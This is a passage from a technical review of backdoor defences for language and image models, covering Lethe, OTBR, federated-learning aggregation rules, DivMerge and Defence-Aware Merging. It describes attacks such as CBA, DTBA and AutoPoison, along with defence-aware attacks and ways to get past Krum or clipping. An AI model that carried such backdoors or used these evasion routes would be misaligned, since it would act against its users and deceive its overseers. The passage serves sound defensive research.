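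Lethe also changes the prompt. The defender uses the TextRank algorithm to pick out keywords in the user's input, looks up their definitions in the WordNet dictionary database, and adds the definitions to the input. The defender hopes this harmless text will draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

### How well Lethe worked on classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama, Llama 2 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. For classification they used SST-2 and Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. A tenth of the Emotion training data is about 1,600 tweets.

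The experiments used five attacks. CBA poisons the training data so that the backdoor activates only when several trigger words appear together. BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT write the backdoor directly into a few layers of a finished model, and LWP concentrates on the early layers, which later fine-tuning changes least. The table shows results in percent for Llama 2 on SST-2. In the table, "Fine-tuning" means training the suspect model further on clean data.

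| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, Lethe | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100 | 100 | 6.6 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| BadEdit | 100 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 71.8 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| ROME | 100 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 91.2 | 74.8 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 70.4 | 90.1 | 70.6 |
| LWP | 73.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

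Lethe's clearest advantage was against CBA, which fine-tuning did not weaken at all. Against the other four attacks, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) about as far as Lethe did and gave higher accuracy, by as much as 19.5 points. But fine-tuning was much slower, taking well over three hours on Emotion compared with about half an hour for Lethe.

Results on the other models were similar. With Lethe, ASR was at most 8.9% in every classification test, and the highest figures came from GPT-J. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ASR for CBA on Emotion was 5.2%, compared with 3.1% on the smaller version. Applying Lethe to models that had no backdoor changed their accuracy by less than one point, so a defender who isn't sure whether a model has a backdoor loses little accuracy by using it.

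The lowest ASRs are weaker evidence of purification than they seem. After the ROME attack, the merged model never gave the attacker's label to a triggered review, but it misclassified a quarter of ordinary reviews. If the trigger no longer had any effect, nearly all of these errors must have been on reviews whose correct label was the attacker's. SST-2 has about equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the model would have misclassified about half of the reviews with that label. That would mean it was either biased against the label or often gave no valid answer. Either fault would lower the ASR even if the backdoor remained. A clean-model baseline would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't give one for SST-2.

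Almost all of the protection came from the merge. With CBA on Emotion, merging alone reduced GPT2-XL's ASR from 74.9% to 4.7%, the dictionary definitions alone reduced it only to 61.9%, and using both reduced it to about 3.5%. Across all five attacks on GPT2-XL, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1, the definitions alone lowered the ASR on Emotion by 0 to 13 points. In one case, Llama 2 with CBA, adding the definitions to the merge helped more, lowering the ASR from 12.9% to 3.1%.

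The merging rule affected the results in some tests. For BadEdit on Emotion, TIES left an ASR of 22.5% and reduced accuracy to 52.6%, whereas SLERP gave an ASR of 5.2% and an accuracy of 84.3%. This fits the earlier finding that TIES tends to preserve backdoors in merges of two models.

### The earlier version: information conflicts

Lethe developed from a method that mostly the same researchers had published a year earlier. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, also fine-tuned a model with LoRA on about a tenth of the clean data and merged it with the suspect model, using a linear merge by default. They called the fine-tuned model a "conflict model" because they expected its knowledge to contradict the backdoor, but in practice it is the same kind of clean model that Lethe uses.

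The bigger difference is in the prompt. The 2024 method asks the suspect model for an answer and the evidence behind it. GPT-3.5 then rewrites this evidence to contradict the answer, and the defender feeds it back with the original question. If the suspect model offers no useful evidence, GPT-3.5 explains the keywords instead. Unlike Lethe's dictionary lookup, this method needs a second language model for every query, which adds expense and sends users' inputs to another company.

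Used alone, the prompt changes mostly had little effect on accuracy or attack success rate, although contradicting the model's evidence could be expected to cause errors on ordinary inputs, where the first answer is usually right. The models may have given the added text little weight.

For CBA, the two papers report these ASRs, in percent:

| Model | Emotion, information conflicts | Emotion, Lethe | SST-2, information conflicts | SST-2, Lethe |
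|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-J | 11.2 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama | 8.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

Lethe did better on Emotion, but there was no consistent difference on SST-2. This comparison deserves little weight, because many of the papers' other results are identical. All five GPT2-XL results on Emotion match after rounding, in both ASR and accuracy, and so do all six results for GPT2-XL and Llama 2 on a set of conversations. Yet the papers describe different default merging rules, prompt methods and ways of scoring conversations. Some of the figures in *Lethe* may therefore come from the earlier experiments, and in any case the two papers aren't independent tests.

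The 2024 abstract also says that the method keeps clean accuracy above 90%. This was true in many of the CBA and LWP tests, but accuracy was often much lower in the tests with editing attacks. For Llama with MEMIT on SST-2, it was 60.7% before the defence and 62.6% after.

### What counts as success when a model writes text?

Successful attacks on a classifier are easy to count because the backdoor produces a particular label. A backdoored chatbot might praise a company, refuse harmless requests or explain how to commit a crime, and it could word each response in many ways, so experimenters have to decide which answers count as a successful attack.

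Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on Chat-Backdoor, a set of conversations, using GPT-4o as the judge. It decided whether each answer to a triggered prompt was harmful, and whether each answer to an ordinary prompt was helpful. The hardest attack was DTBA, which spreads its triggers over several turns of a conversation and then makes the model answer requests that it should refuse. The ASRs, in percent, were:

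| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | BEEAR | CleanGen | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65.0 | 22.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama 2 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 26.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 |

BEEAR searches for internal changes that bring out harmful answers, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. CleanGen leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than a clean reference model does. The test set had only 100 conversations, so an ASR of about 10% has a margin of error of roughly six points. The differences between BEEAR, CleanGen and Lethe on Llama 2 are too small to be meaningful.

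GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed to look for harmful content such as hate speech and encouragement of crime. That suits DTBA but may not suit the other two attacks, AutoPoison and VPI. AutoPoison can make a model promote a brand or refuse reasonable requests, and VPI can make it behave as if it had received a hidden instruction about some topic. A judge looking for harmful content could easily pass an advertisement or a polite refusal, so Lethe's ASRs of 0% to 4% for AutoPoison and VPI are hard to interpret.

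A low harmfulness score can also mean that the defence has broken the model, since gibberish is scored as harmless. Defences should therefore be tested for their effect on ordinary ability too, because a model that has lost it isn't usefully repaired, however low its ASR. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 solved an average of 49.0% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. They solved 2.2% after a standard pruning defence and 30.9% after fine-tuning.

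Chen and colleagues also used HumanEval, with a backdoor that added a particular line to the model's code. A simple text search is enough to detect this attack. Lethe reduced the ASR from 43% to 0% on Llama, from 29% to 4% on Llama 2 and from 10% to 0% on DeepSeek-R1, and no model's score fell by more than two problems. However, the backdoored models had solved only 12 to 21 of the 164 problems before Lethe was applied, so the test could show little loss of ability. The damage was clearer in one of the chat tests, AutoPoison on DeepSeek-R1, where Lethe lowered the ASR from 5% to 0% but the share of helpful answers fell from 93% to 79%.

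Experimenters also need to test the model on harmful requests without the trigger. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse such requests. A defence could therefore disable the trigger but make the model less safe when the trigger is absent.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) offers a stricter definition of success that doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. A repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the original model would have answered the same prompt without the trigger. If $\theta$ is the backdoored model, $\theta'$ the repaired one, $x$ a prompt and $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted, then

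$$p_{\theta'}(\,\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to each possible answer. This covers a change of style or an unwarranted refusal as well as harmful content, and gibberish would fail. An experimenter still has to choose how to measure the similarity of two sets of answers. The test also requires the trigger, so it can help researchers compare defences but can't tell a cleaner whether their own model is safe.

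### How strong a backdoor can one clean partner dilute?

When Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored BERT model with one clean model, the attacks they tested still worked on at least a third of triggered SST-2 reviews. With Lethe, which also merged in one clean model, attacks worked on below 7% of triggered reviews from the same dataset. The difference could come from the attacks, Lethe's larger models or the clean model's share in the merge.

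An experiment in the 2024 paper suggests that the strength of the backdoor matters a lot. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one model on clean Emotion data and another on backdoored examples only, then merged them. The merged model had 92% accuracy and an ASR of 83%. They took this as ordinary merging behaviour, in which the result inherits the abilities of both models. But it also means that merging in a well-trained clean model did not remove the backdoor when the other model was trained only on backdoored examples. A model trained that way would probably perform badly on ordinary inputs, so a customer would be likely to reject it, but an attacker could aim for a compromise between backdoor strength and ordinary performance.

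Both papers test an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one, hoping to cancel out the clean model that the defender will add. With CBA on Emotion, the ASR before the defence was between 70.7% and 100%, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues found that Lethe reduced it to between 8.6% and 15.3%, with accuracy of about 90%. These results are somewhat worse than those against the ordinary attack.

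This test is fairly mild because the attacker tries to weaken the clean model's contribution but doesn't enlarge the backdoor vector. LoBAM and the strengthened attacks of Pawlak and colleagues survived merging in image models by enlarging it. Without a similar test on Lethe, it's hard to know how well it would work against a determined attacker.

Lethe's results also may not carry over to clean-label attacks, since none of the five classification attacks used to test it was of this kind. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, so every label stays correct. A dirty-label attack changes the labels of triggered examples. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested four defences on both kinds, though none of the four uses merging. On Llama 3.1, BEEAR reduced the average ASR of dirty-label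 attacks to 17.3% but left that of clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard reduced the average ASR of clean-label attacks to 30.6% but left that of dirty-label attacks at 91.7%.

### Does the merge add anything to the clean training?

Lethe combines two things that might each explain its results: training a model on clean data and merging that model with the suspect one. Chen and colleagues reported figures in 2024 that help to separate them, from a test on Emotion:

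| Model | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 72 | 93 |
| Clean model alone, trained on 10% of the data | 6 | 93 |
| The two merged | 8 | 92 |

The clean model on its own was slightly better than the merged model on both measures, so a defender who had trained it could have used it and discarded the suspect model. In the linear merge, this corresponds to $t = 1$, which was at least as good as the value used.

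After the editing attacks, merging may even have produced models less accurate than the clean model alone. The suspect models in those tests were poor classifiers, and Lethe's merged versions reached between 71.8% and 88.7% accuracy on Emotion. A clean model trained on a tenth of the data reached about 93% here. If that is typical, mixing in the suspect model lowered its accuracy.

The results show that the starting point for clean training matters. Fine-tuning the suspect Llama 2 on clean data left CBA's ASR at 100%, perhaps because clean examples never contain the trigger and so don't train the model to change its response to it. Starting again from the trusted base avoids the backdoor altogether, which is a reason to train a clean model, with or without a merge.

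A defender can also use a clean model as a reference, without merging it. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested CleanGen this way on Llama 2, with a clean LoRA model as the reference. The ASR fell from 89.95% to 0% for CBA and from 98.75% to 0% for another attack, and the score on ordinary prompts didn't fall. But the defender has to run both models at once, and the reference must suit the task. CleanGen also did badly on GPT2-XL in the DTBA test, even though it used Lethe's own clean model as its reference.

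Merging would be more worthwhile if the suspect model had learned something that the defender's small dataset couldn't teach. A company might have trained it on far more data, for example, or for several tasks of which the defender can check only one. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only on the tasks they had trained the clean models for, so their results don't show whether a merge would keep the suspect model's other skills. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. It found that removing a backdoor by changing a model's weights carried a higher risk than CleanGen of making the model less capable, because training in a backdoor can also change weights that matter for ordinary skills.

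*BackFlush* also objects that the information-conflict method needs a model known to be clean. Here the defender trains that model, but still needs a trusted base model and trusted data. Someone who has only the suspect model can't use either method.

### Making a partner from the suspect model itself

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), a method for a defender who has only a backdoored image classifier. OTBR damages a copy of the model, which removes the backdoor but also lowers accuracy, then merges the copy with the original to recover the lost accuracy.

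To find the neurons that hold the backdoor, the defender generates random noise images with random labels and trains the model to get them wrong, for 20 steps. This is called random unlearning. For each neuron $j$, the defender then adds up how far its weights have moved:

$$\text{NWC}_j = \big\|\theta_j^{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_j^{\text{suspect}}\big\|_1$$

NWC stands for neuron weight change. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most in random unlearning also tend to change most when the model unlearns real poisoned images. Unlearning poisoned images would reveal the backdoor neurons directly, but it requires the trigger, so the defender uses noise as a rough substitute. The defender then goes back to the original model and prunes the 5% of neurons that changed most by setting their weights to zero.

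Pruning removes the backdoor but also much of the model's ability. Other defences recover that ability by fine-tuning on clean data, which this defender doesn't have. Averaging the pruned model with the original brings the backdoor back, because the two models differ only in the pruned neurons and the average restores those at half strength.

OTBR avoids this by filling the gaps with copies of clean neurons before it merges the models. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the material is the pruned model's neurons, the places are the neuron positions in the original model, and the cost $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the weights of neuron $i$ in the pruned model and neuron $j$ in the original. The defender looks for the amounts $T_{ij}$ that minimise

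$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Each of the pruned model's $n$ neurons supplies the same amount, $1/n$. Each position receives an amount $\beta_j$ in proportion to its NWC, so the positions that held the backdoor receive the most. The new neuron at position $j$ is the weighted average of whatever arrives there:

$$\tilde\theta_j = \frac{1}{\beta_j}\sum_i T_{ij}\,\theta_i$$

As a simplified example, suppose a layer has three clean neurons and one pruned neuron, with NWCs of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Each clean neuron supplies a third of the material, while each clean position should receive an eighth and the pruned position five eighths. The optimal plan keeps an eighth at each clean neuron's own position and sends the rest to the pruned one. The clean neurons therefore stay the same, and an equal mixture of all three fills the pruned position. The full method works through the network layer by layer,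 adjusting each layer's inputs to match the changes in the layer before.

The defender then averages this repaired copy with the original. This brings back each backdoor neuron at half weight, combined with a blend of clean neurons in the same position. Lin and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that this dilutes the backdoor while keeping the useful skill.

The method relies on the NWCs to direct clean neurons towards the backdoor's positions. When Lin and colleagues replaced the NWCs with equal or random amounts, it no longer worked reliably. The method doesn't need alignment in the usual sense of matching up the neurons of separately trained networks, because the pruned copy's neurons are already in the same order as the original's.

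Tests on CIFAR-10 separated the effects of pruning, averaging and alignment. The Blended attack mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and the LF and SSBA attacks use patterns that are hard to see. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning only | Pruning and plain averaging | Pruning, alignment and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 / 91.3 | 1.6 / 85.0 | 81.1 / 91.3 | 1.1 / 90.1 |
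| Blended | 99.9 / 93.5 | 4.7 / 69.1 | 16.8 / 92.1 | 1.6 / 92.0 |
| LF | 99.3 / 93.2 | 0.8 / 54.2 | 60.4 / 91.0 | 9.7 / 87.7 |
| SSBA | 97.9 / 92.9 | 0.0 / 40.6 | 40.6 / 89.8 | 9.5 / 85.3 |

In OTBR, pruning removed the backdoors, and the aligned merge recovered most of the lost accuracy. Plain averaging recovered slightly more accuracy but largely restored three of the four backdoors. The merge therefore contributes to OTBR's result, whereas in Lethe the clean model might have been enough by itself.

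Lin and colleagues ran 16 tests, using seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They counted a defence as successful if the ASR fell below 20% and accuracy dropped by less than ten points. OTBR succeeded in all 16 tests. The best of five rival methods that used 5% of the clean data succeeded in 10, and the only other method that used no data succeeded in 2. On average, OTBR lowered the ASR by 93.7 points and accuracy by 3.0.

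The method is also fast, taking about three seconds on CIFAR-10. In the extended version, *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), OTBR kept the ASR of BadNets at or below 2.3% for poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.1%. Results on other networks were more mixed. On VGG19-BN, the LF attack still had an ASR of 18.4%, close to the limit for success, and the rival data-free method did better, at 14.6%.

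All of these tests used convolutional networks, which are much smaller than the language models in the Lethe experiments, and none involved an attacker who knew about OTBR. Such an attacker might try to spread the backdoor over more neurons, or over neurons the model also needs for ordinary images, so that pruning would miss some of it or do more damage. A defender without data would have trouble noticing either problem. They couldn't measure the repaired model's accuracy, or use it to choose how many neurons to prune and how much of the original model to mix back in.

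## Can a merge algorithm find suspicious updates and down-weight them?

Someone who has no clean model to merge with another can still compare the task vectors of all the models in the merge. If one differs greatly from the rest, a merge algorithm could give it less weight or ignore its most unusual changes.

### Screening rules from federated learning

The idea of down-weighting suspicious updates comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model on their private data. They send their weight updates to a server, which combines them and sends the result back for another round. If the server takes a plain average, a single malicious participant can move the result anywhere, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) explains. Researchers have therefore designed rules that limit the influence of unusual updates.

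The coordinate-wise trimmed mean treats each weight separately, dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. Suppose five models have changed the same weight by −0.01, 0.00, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The ordinary mean is 0.088, nearly all of it due to the last model. Dropping one value from each end leaves 0.00, 0.02 and 0.03, with a mean of 0.017. Dropping all but the middle value gives the median, 0.02.

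Krum compares whole models instead of single weights. According to *Cronus* (2019), it assumes that honest updates lie close together. If at most $f$ of $n$ models are malicious, Krum gives each model the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ models closest to model $i$. It then returns the model with the lowest score and discards all the others.

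The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the models:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\theta_i - \theta\|$$

If the distances were squared, the result would be the ordinary mean. Without the square, a distant model pulls no harder than a nearby one, so a single extreme model can't move the result very far.

These rules can stop backdoors when all participants train for the same task. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested them with four participants. The attack success rate (ASR) was 94.9% with plain averaging, 49.8% with the trimmed mean and 6.4% with Krum. The median gave the same result as the trimmed mean because, with four values, both average the middle two.

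### When the unusual update is an honest skill

In a multi-task merge, the change of 0.40 might come from the only model that can read traffic signs, and the trimmed mean would still delete it. A rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish a backdoor from a skill that only one model has. Krum would be even less useful to the collector, because it would return one specialist model and discard the others' skills.

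TIES would probably keep the whole 0.40 instead, which helps accuracy if the change is a skill but harms security if it is a backdoor.

A backdoored model is harder to notice when the honest models are already far apart, as they are when they were trained for different tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks, while Pawlak and colleagues measured about 0.55 for the same task. Suppose every honest task vector has length 1 and a backdoor adds a change of length 0.5 in an unrelated direction. In a single-task merge, honest models are 0.95 apart and the backdoored one is 1.07 from each of them, or 13% further. In a multi-task merge, the distances are 1.38 and 1.47, a difference of only 6%.

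The geometric median has a similar problem. If all task vectors have the same length and every pair is equally similar, it equals the ordinary mean, so it protects no better than weight averaging. It reduces the influence of a task vector that is much longer than the others, but clean models' task vectors also differ in length, and *DisTaC* (2025) identifies this as a common reason merges perform poorly. It recommends shrinking the longer vectors instead of stretching the shorter ones, which might also weaken an oversized backdoor. However, an attacker can keep the backdoored model's task vector to an ordinary length, as LoBAM did when the clean models had been fully fine-tuned.

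Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, use a definition that helps to show how much protection these rules can guarantee. Let $\bar v$ be the average of the $n - f$ honest vectors. A rule is robust if its output $r$ always satisfies

$$\|r - \bar v\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f} \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|v_i - \bar v\|^2$$

for some constant $\kappa$. The more the honest vectors disagree, the further an attacker may be able to move the result. For the trimmed mean,

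$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

which is 1.875 for six models of which one is malicious.

With the similarities above and task vectors of length 1, this guarantee is weak for merges of six models. In a multi-task merge, the honest average has length 0.48, but the output can be up to 1.20 away from it. The base model, which has none of the new skills, is only 0.48 away. In a single-task merge, the honest average has length 0.80 and the limit is 0.82, so the output can still be slightly farther from the average than the base model is. With twenty models for one task, the average has length 0.76 and the limit drops to 0.39, so the guarantee begins to be useful. These are worst cases, and a rule may do much better in practice, but they suggest that screening needs a large pool of models for the same task, which is also where plain averaging works best.

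Even a result close to the honest average can be wrong. Dhasade and colleagues point out that if the two highest class scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can swap them. They studied a system in which a server combines the predictions of separate models instead of merging the models. In a test with 17 models, 4 of them malicious, adding a trimmed mean to the trained network that combined the predictions raised accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 47% to 67% on CIFAR-100, but by no more than one point on CIFAR-10 and AG News. This approach also requires running every model on every input, which merging is meant to avoid.

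### Has anyone tried these rules on a one-shot merge?

There seem to be no published tests of Krum, trimmed means or medians on a one-shot merge that contains a backdoored model. Results from federated learning are only a rough guide because the server there combines updates over many rounds, so a participant whose honest update is discarded in one round can contribute again in the next. A one-shot merge has no later round in which to recover what the rule discards.

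Even in federated learning, discarding unusual updates can harm the model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes a word-prediction model that lost a lot of accuracy when the server combined updates using a median, even though nobody was attacking it. The paper also notes that an attacker can get past Krum by submitting a backdoored model close to the current shared one. Krum may then select it as the next shared model, which gives the attacker complete control of that model instead of a small share in an average.

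The nearest thing to a direct test is in *RogueMerge* (2026), which applied norm clipping to merged language models. This rule limits the length of each task vector to some maximum $c$:

$$\tau_i \leftarrow \tau_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|\tau_i\|}\right)$$

The test used an attack designed to survive merging, which succeeded about 99% of the time before clipping. Enough clipping to reduce this to about 40% also lowered the merged model's average performance by 10%. A stricter limit removed the backdoor but lowered performance by 20%, leaving the model well below an ordinary clean merge. Clipping barely affected two other attacks, which made the model follow injected instructions or reveal its hidden prompt. *RogueMerge* suggests that these attacks don't rely on large weight changes.

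### Two merging rules that weigh models by how unusual they are

The two recent merging methods below use similar statistics for other purposes. Neither was built to resist backdoors or tested against them, but both have features that someone might mistake for protection.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, introduced a method called RESM for combining language models trained to be helpful, honest or harmless. It includes "outlier-aware weighting", which works on one layer at a time. For each row of a layer's weights, RESM calculates the mean and standard deviation of the sizes of a model's changes. It keeps only changes more than three standard deviations above the mean and adds up their sizes. If $o_i$ is the total for model $i$, that model's weight in the layer is

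$$\alpha_i = \frac{o_i}{\sum_j o_j}$$

A model with more large outliers therefore gets more influence. If three models have totals of 1, 1 and 8, their weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A security screen would instead give the third model less influence. If a backdoor consisted of a few very large changes, RESM could strengthen it.

The weighting makes sense for its intended purpose, since large changes may matter more and small ones may be noise. On Llama 3, RESM improved the combined score for the three goals by 15.0% over the starting model, compared with 13.6% without outlier weighting. But the name "outlier weighting" doesn't mean that the method guards against unusual models.

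DivMerge does give less weight to unusual models. Saha, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging*, developed it for hospitals that want to detect heart defects in ultrasound videos of fetuses but can't share patient data. Three hospitals each trained a model for this task. DivMerge finds the geometric median $\theta^*$ of the three and weights each model by

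$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\lambda\|\theta_i - \theta^*\|}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda\|\theta_j - \theta^*\|}}$$

DivMerge uses $\lambda = 0.005$, so models at distances of 20, 20 and 200 from the median would get merging weights of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17. If an individual parameter differs too much from the median's value, relative to the parameter's own size, DivMerge also replaces it with the median's value.

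On videos from the three hospitals, the merged model had an average F1 score of 83.9, compared with 79.9 for weight averaging and 81.8 for the separate models. F1 combines how many defects a model finds with how often its alarms are right. The method helped the two hospitals with less data, but the hospital with the most data did slightly better with its own model.

All three hospitals were honest and worked on the same task, which is the easiest case for this kind of rule. DivMerge would presumably reduce the influence of a backdoored model whose weights were far from the others, but a backdoored model with weights close to the others would keep its full share. An honest hospital with unusual patients could also lose some influence.

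### How Defence-Aware Merging works

Distance from the other models is a poor sign of a backdoor when the models do different tasks. Yang and colleagues instead look for weights that make the merged model sensitive to small changes in its input. They designed their method, Defence-Aware Merging (DAM, ICLR 2025), for the collector's situation.

DAM uses masks, which hold one number between 0 and 1 for each weight in the network. A value of 1 keeps the change that fine-tuning made to that weight, and 0 returns the weight to its value in the base model. If $M$ is a mask and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, the merged model is

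$$\theta(M, \lambda) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_j \lambda_j\,(M \odot \tau_j)$$

The design has two masks. The task-shared mask $M_1$ is meant to remove changes that make the tasks interfere with one another. The backdoor-detection mask $M_2$ is meant to remove changes that belong to backdoors. DAM learns them by repeating these steps:

1. Merge the masked task vectors and adjust the merging coefficients $\lambda$ so that the model works well on ordinary images.
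2. For each task, find a single disturbance $\Delta_i$ that changes the merged model's behaviour when added to that task's images. This is a substitute for the unknown trigger.
3. Adjust the masks so that the merged model works well on both the ordinary images and the disturbed ones.

Finally, the method resets the weights marked by the masks to their values in the base model. This relies on the base model being clean, which Yang and colleagues assume.

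In symbols, if $D_i$ is the set of images for task $i$, DAM looks for the masks that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1, \lambda^*),\, D_i\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1 \odot M_2, \lambda^*),\, D_i + \Delta_i^*\big)\Big]$$

The first term measures performance on ordinary images and the second on disturbed ones. A larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on security. The coefficients and disturbances come from two inner problems:

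$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1, \lambda),\, D_i\big)$$

$$\Delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1 \odot M_2, \lambda^*),\, D_i + \Delta\big)$$

This is called a bi-level problem because the best masks depend on the answers to the inner problems, which themselves depend on the masks.

The images have no labels, so DAM can't measure errors directly and instead uses entropy for $\mathcal{L}$, as AdaMerging does. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. DAM therefore needs unlabelled images for every task, but no training data. Yang and colleagues used unlabelled test images.

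### Can a synthetic disturbance replace the trigger?

DAM depends on the disturbance affecting the same weights as the real trigger. Yang and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Earlier studies found that images disturbed to fool a backdoored model produced internal features similar to those of triggered images, but this didn't happen with clean models. Other work found that triggers tend to shift a model's internal features in roughly the same direction whatever the input, so one disturbance per task might be enough to imitate them.

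Zhu and colleagues are more doubtful about this kind of substitute, citing earlier studies that found a substantial gap between adversarial images and those with real triggers. They say that treating the two as equivalent can harm ordinary accuracy, so their own defence adds conditions to make the substitutes behave more like triggered images. They didn't compare it with DAM, so it isn't known how much those conditions would help.

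Using entropy raises another problem, because it measures how confident the model is, not whether it is right. A real trigger makes a backdoored model very confident in the attacker's class. In the formulas, the disturbances and the masks both minimise entropy on the disturbed images. A merged model that confidently gave the attacker's answer for every disturbed image would therefore do well on the second term with its backdoor fully working. Defences that train on disturbed images usually avoid this by using labels or by comparing the model's answers before and after the disturbance.

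Yang and colleagues' implementation of DAM is also simpler than its description. They set $M_1$ equal to $M_2$ to make the problem easier to solve, and train this single mask with both terms. Their published algorithm resets the disturbances to zero at the start of each pass and adjusts them only once before updating the mask, so they are quite a rough substitute for the trigger.

DAM applies the same mask to all the task vectors, so it doesn't single out a suspicious model and down-weight it. If it resets a weight because of a backdoor in the satellite-image model, the digit model loses its change to that weight too. DAM then enlarges the remaining changes to make up for those it removed. If the mask keeps half of the changes on average, the remaining ones double in size, which would also strengthen any part of a backdoor that the mask missed.

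Yang and colleagues also argue mathematically that DAM reaches a point where security can't improve without some loss of performance. But the argument assumes that the losses are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. This isn't true of neural networks in general, so the case for DAM rests on its experimental results.

### How much did DAM lower the attack success rate?

Yang and colleagues tested DAM on the six image tasks from their study of how backdoors survive and spread. They compared it with Concrete AM, which combines layer-wise AdaMerging with a mask to reduce task interference and is designed only for accuracy. In the table, ASR is averaged over the tasks whose models had backdoors and accuracy over all six tasks, and both are percentages. The attack was TrojViT except where BadViT, another attack on vision transformers, is listed.

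| Models with backdoors | ASR, Concrete AM | ASR, DAM | ASR, separate clean models | Accuracy, Concrete AM | Accuracy, DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45, EuroSAT | 70.8 | 64.5 | 33.2 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| SVHN, DTD | 43.8 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| MNIST, Cars | 11.7 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| MNIST, Cars, RESISC45, EuroSAT | 44.5 | 34.0 | 22.4 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| RESISC45 (BadViT), EuroSAT | 66.1 | 58.2 | 33.2 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
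| RESISC45, EuroSAT, larger CLIP model | 25.2 | 22.8 | 9.4 | 93.4 | 92.3 |

DAM lowered the ASR in every case and reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. This fits the paper's claim that DAM lowers the ASR by 2 to 10 points while losing about 1% of accuracy. But most of the reductions are small compared with the ASR that remained. In the first row, DAM removed 6 of the 38 points between Concrete AM and the clean models. The tables also don't show how much results vary between runs, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

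Both backdoors in the first merge still had a large effect after DAM. The ASR on EuroSAT fell from 95.7% to 85.6%. The ASR on RESISC45 was 43.4%, close to the separate clean model's 42.1%. But when Yang and colleagues ran DAM on two merges in which the RESISC45 and EuroSAT models were clean, the ASR was only 10% to 13% on RESISC45 and 39% to 57% on EuroSAT.

The largest improvement came with four backdoored models, but most of it was on RESISC45, where the ASR fell from 61.3% to 32.3%. On MNIST and EuroSAT it fell by between six and seven points, and on Cars it was already about 2%. SAU, a defence that repairs a model after merging and needs labelled data, had an average ASR of 38.9% on the four tasks, about five points higher than DAM's.

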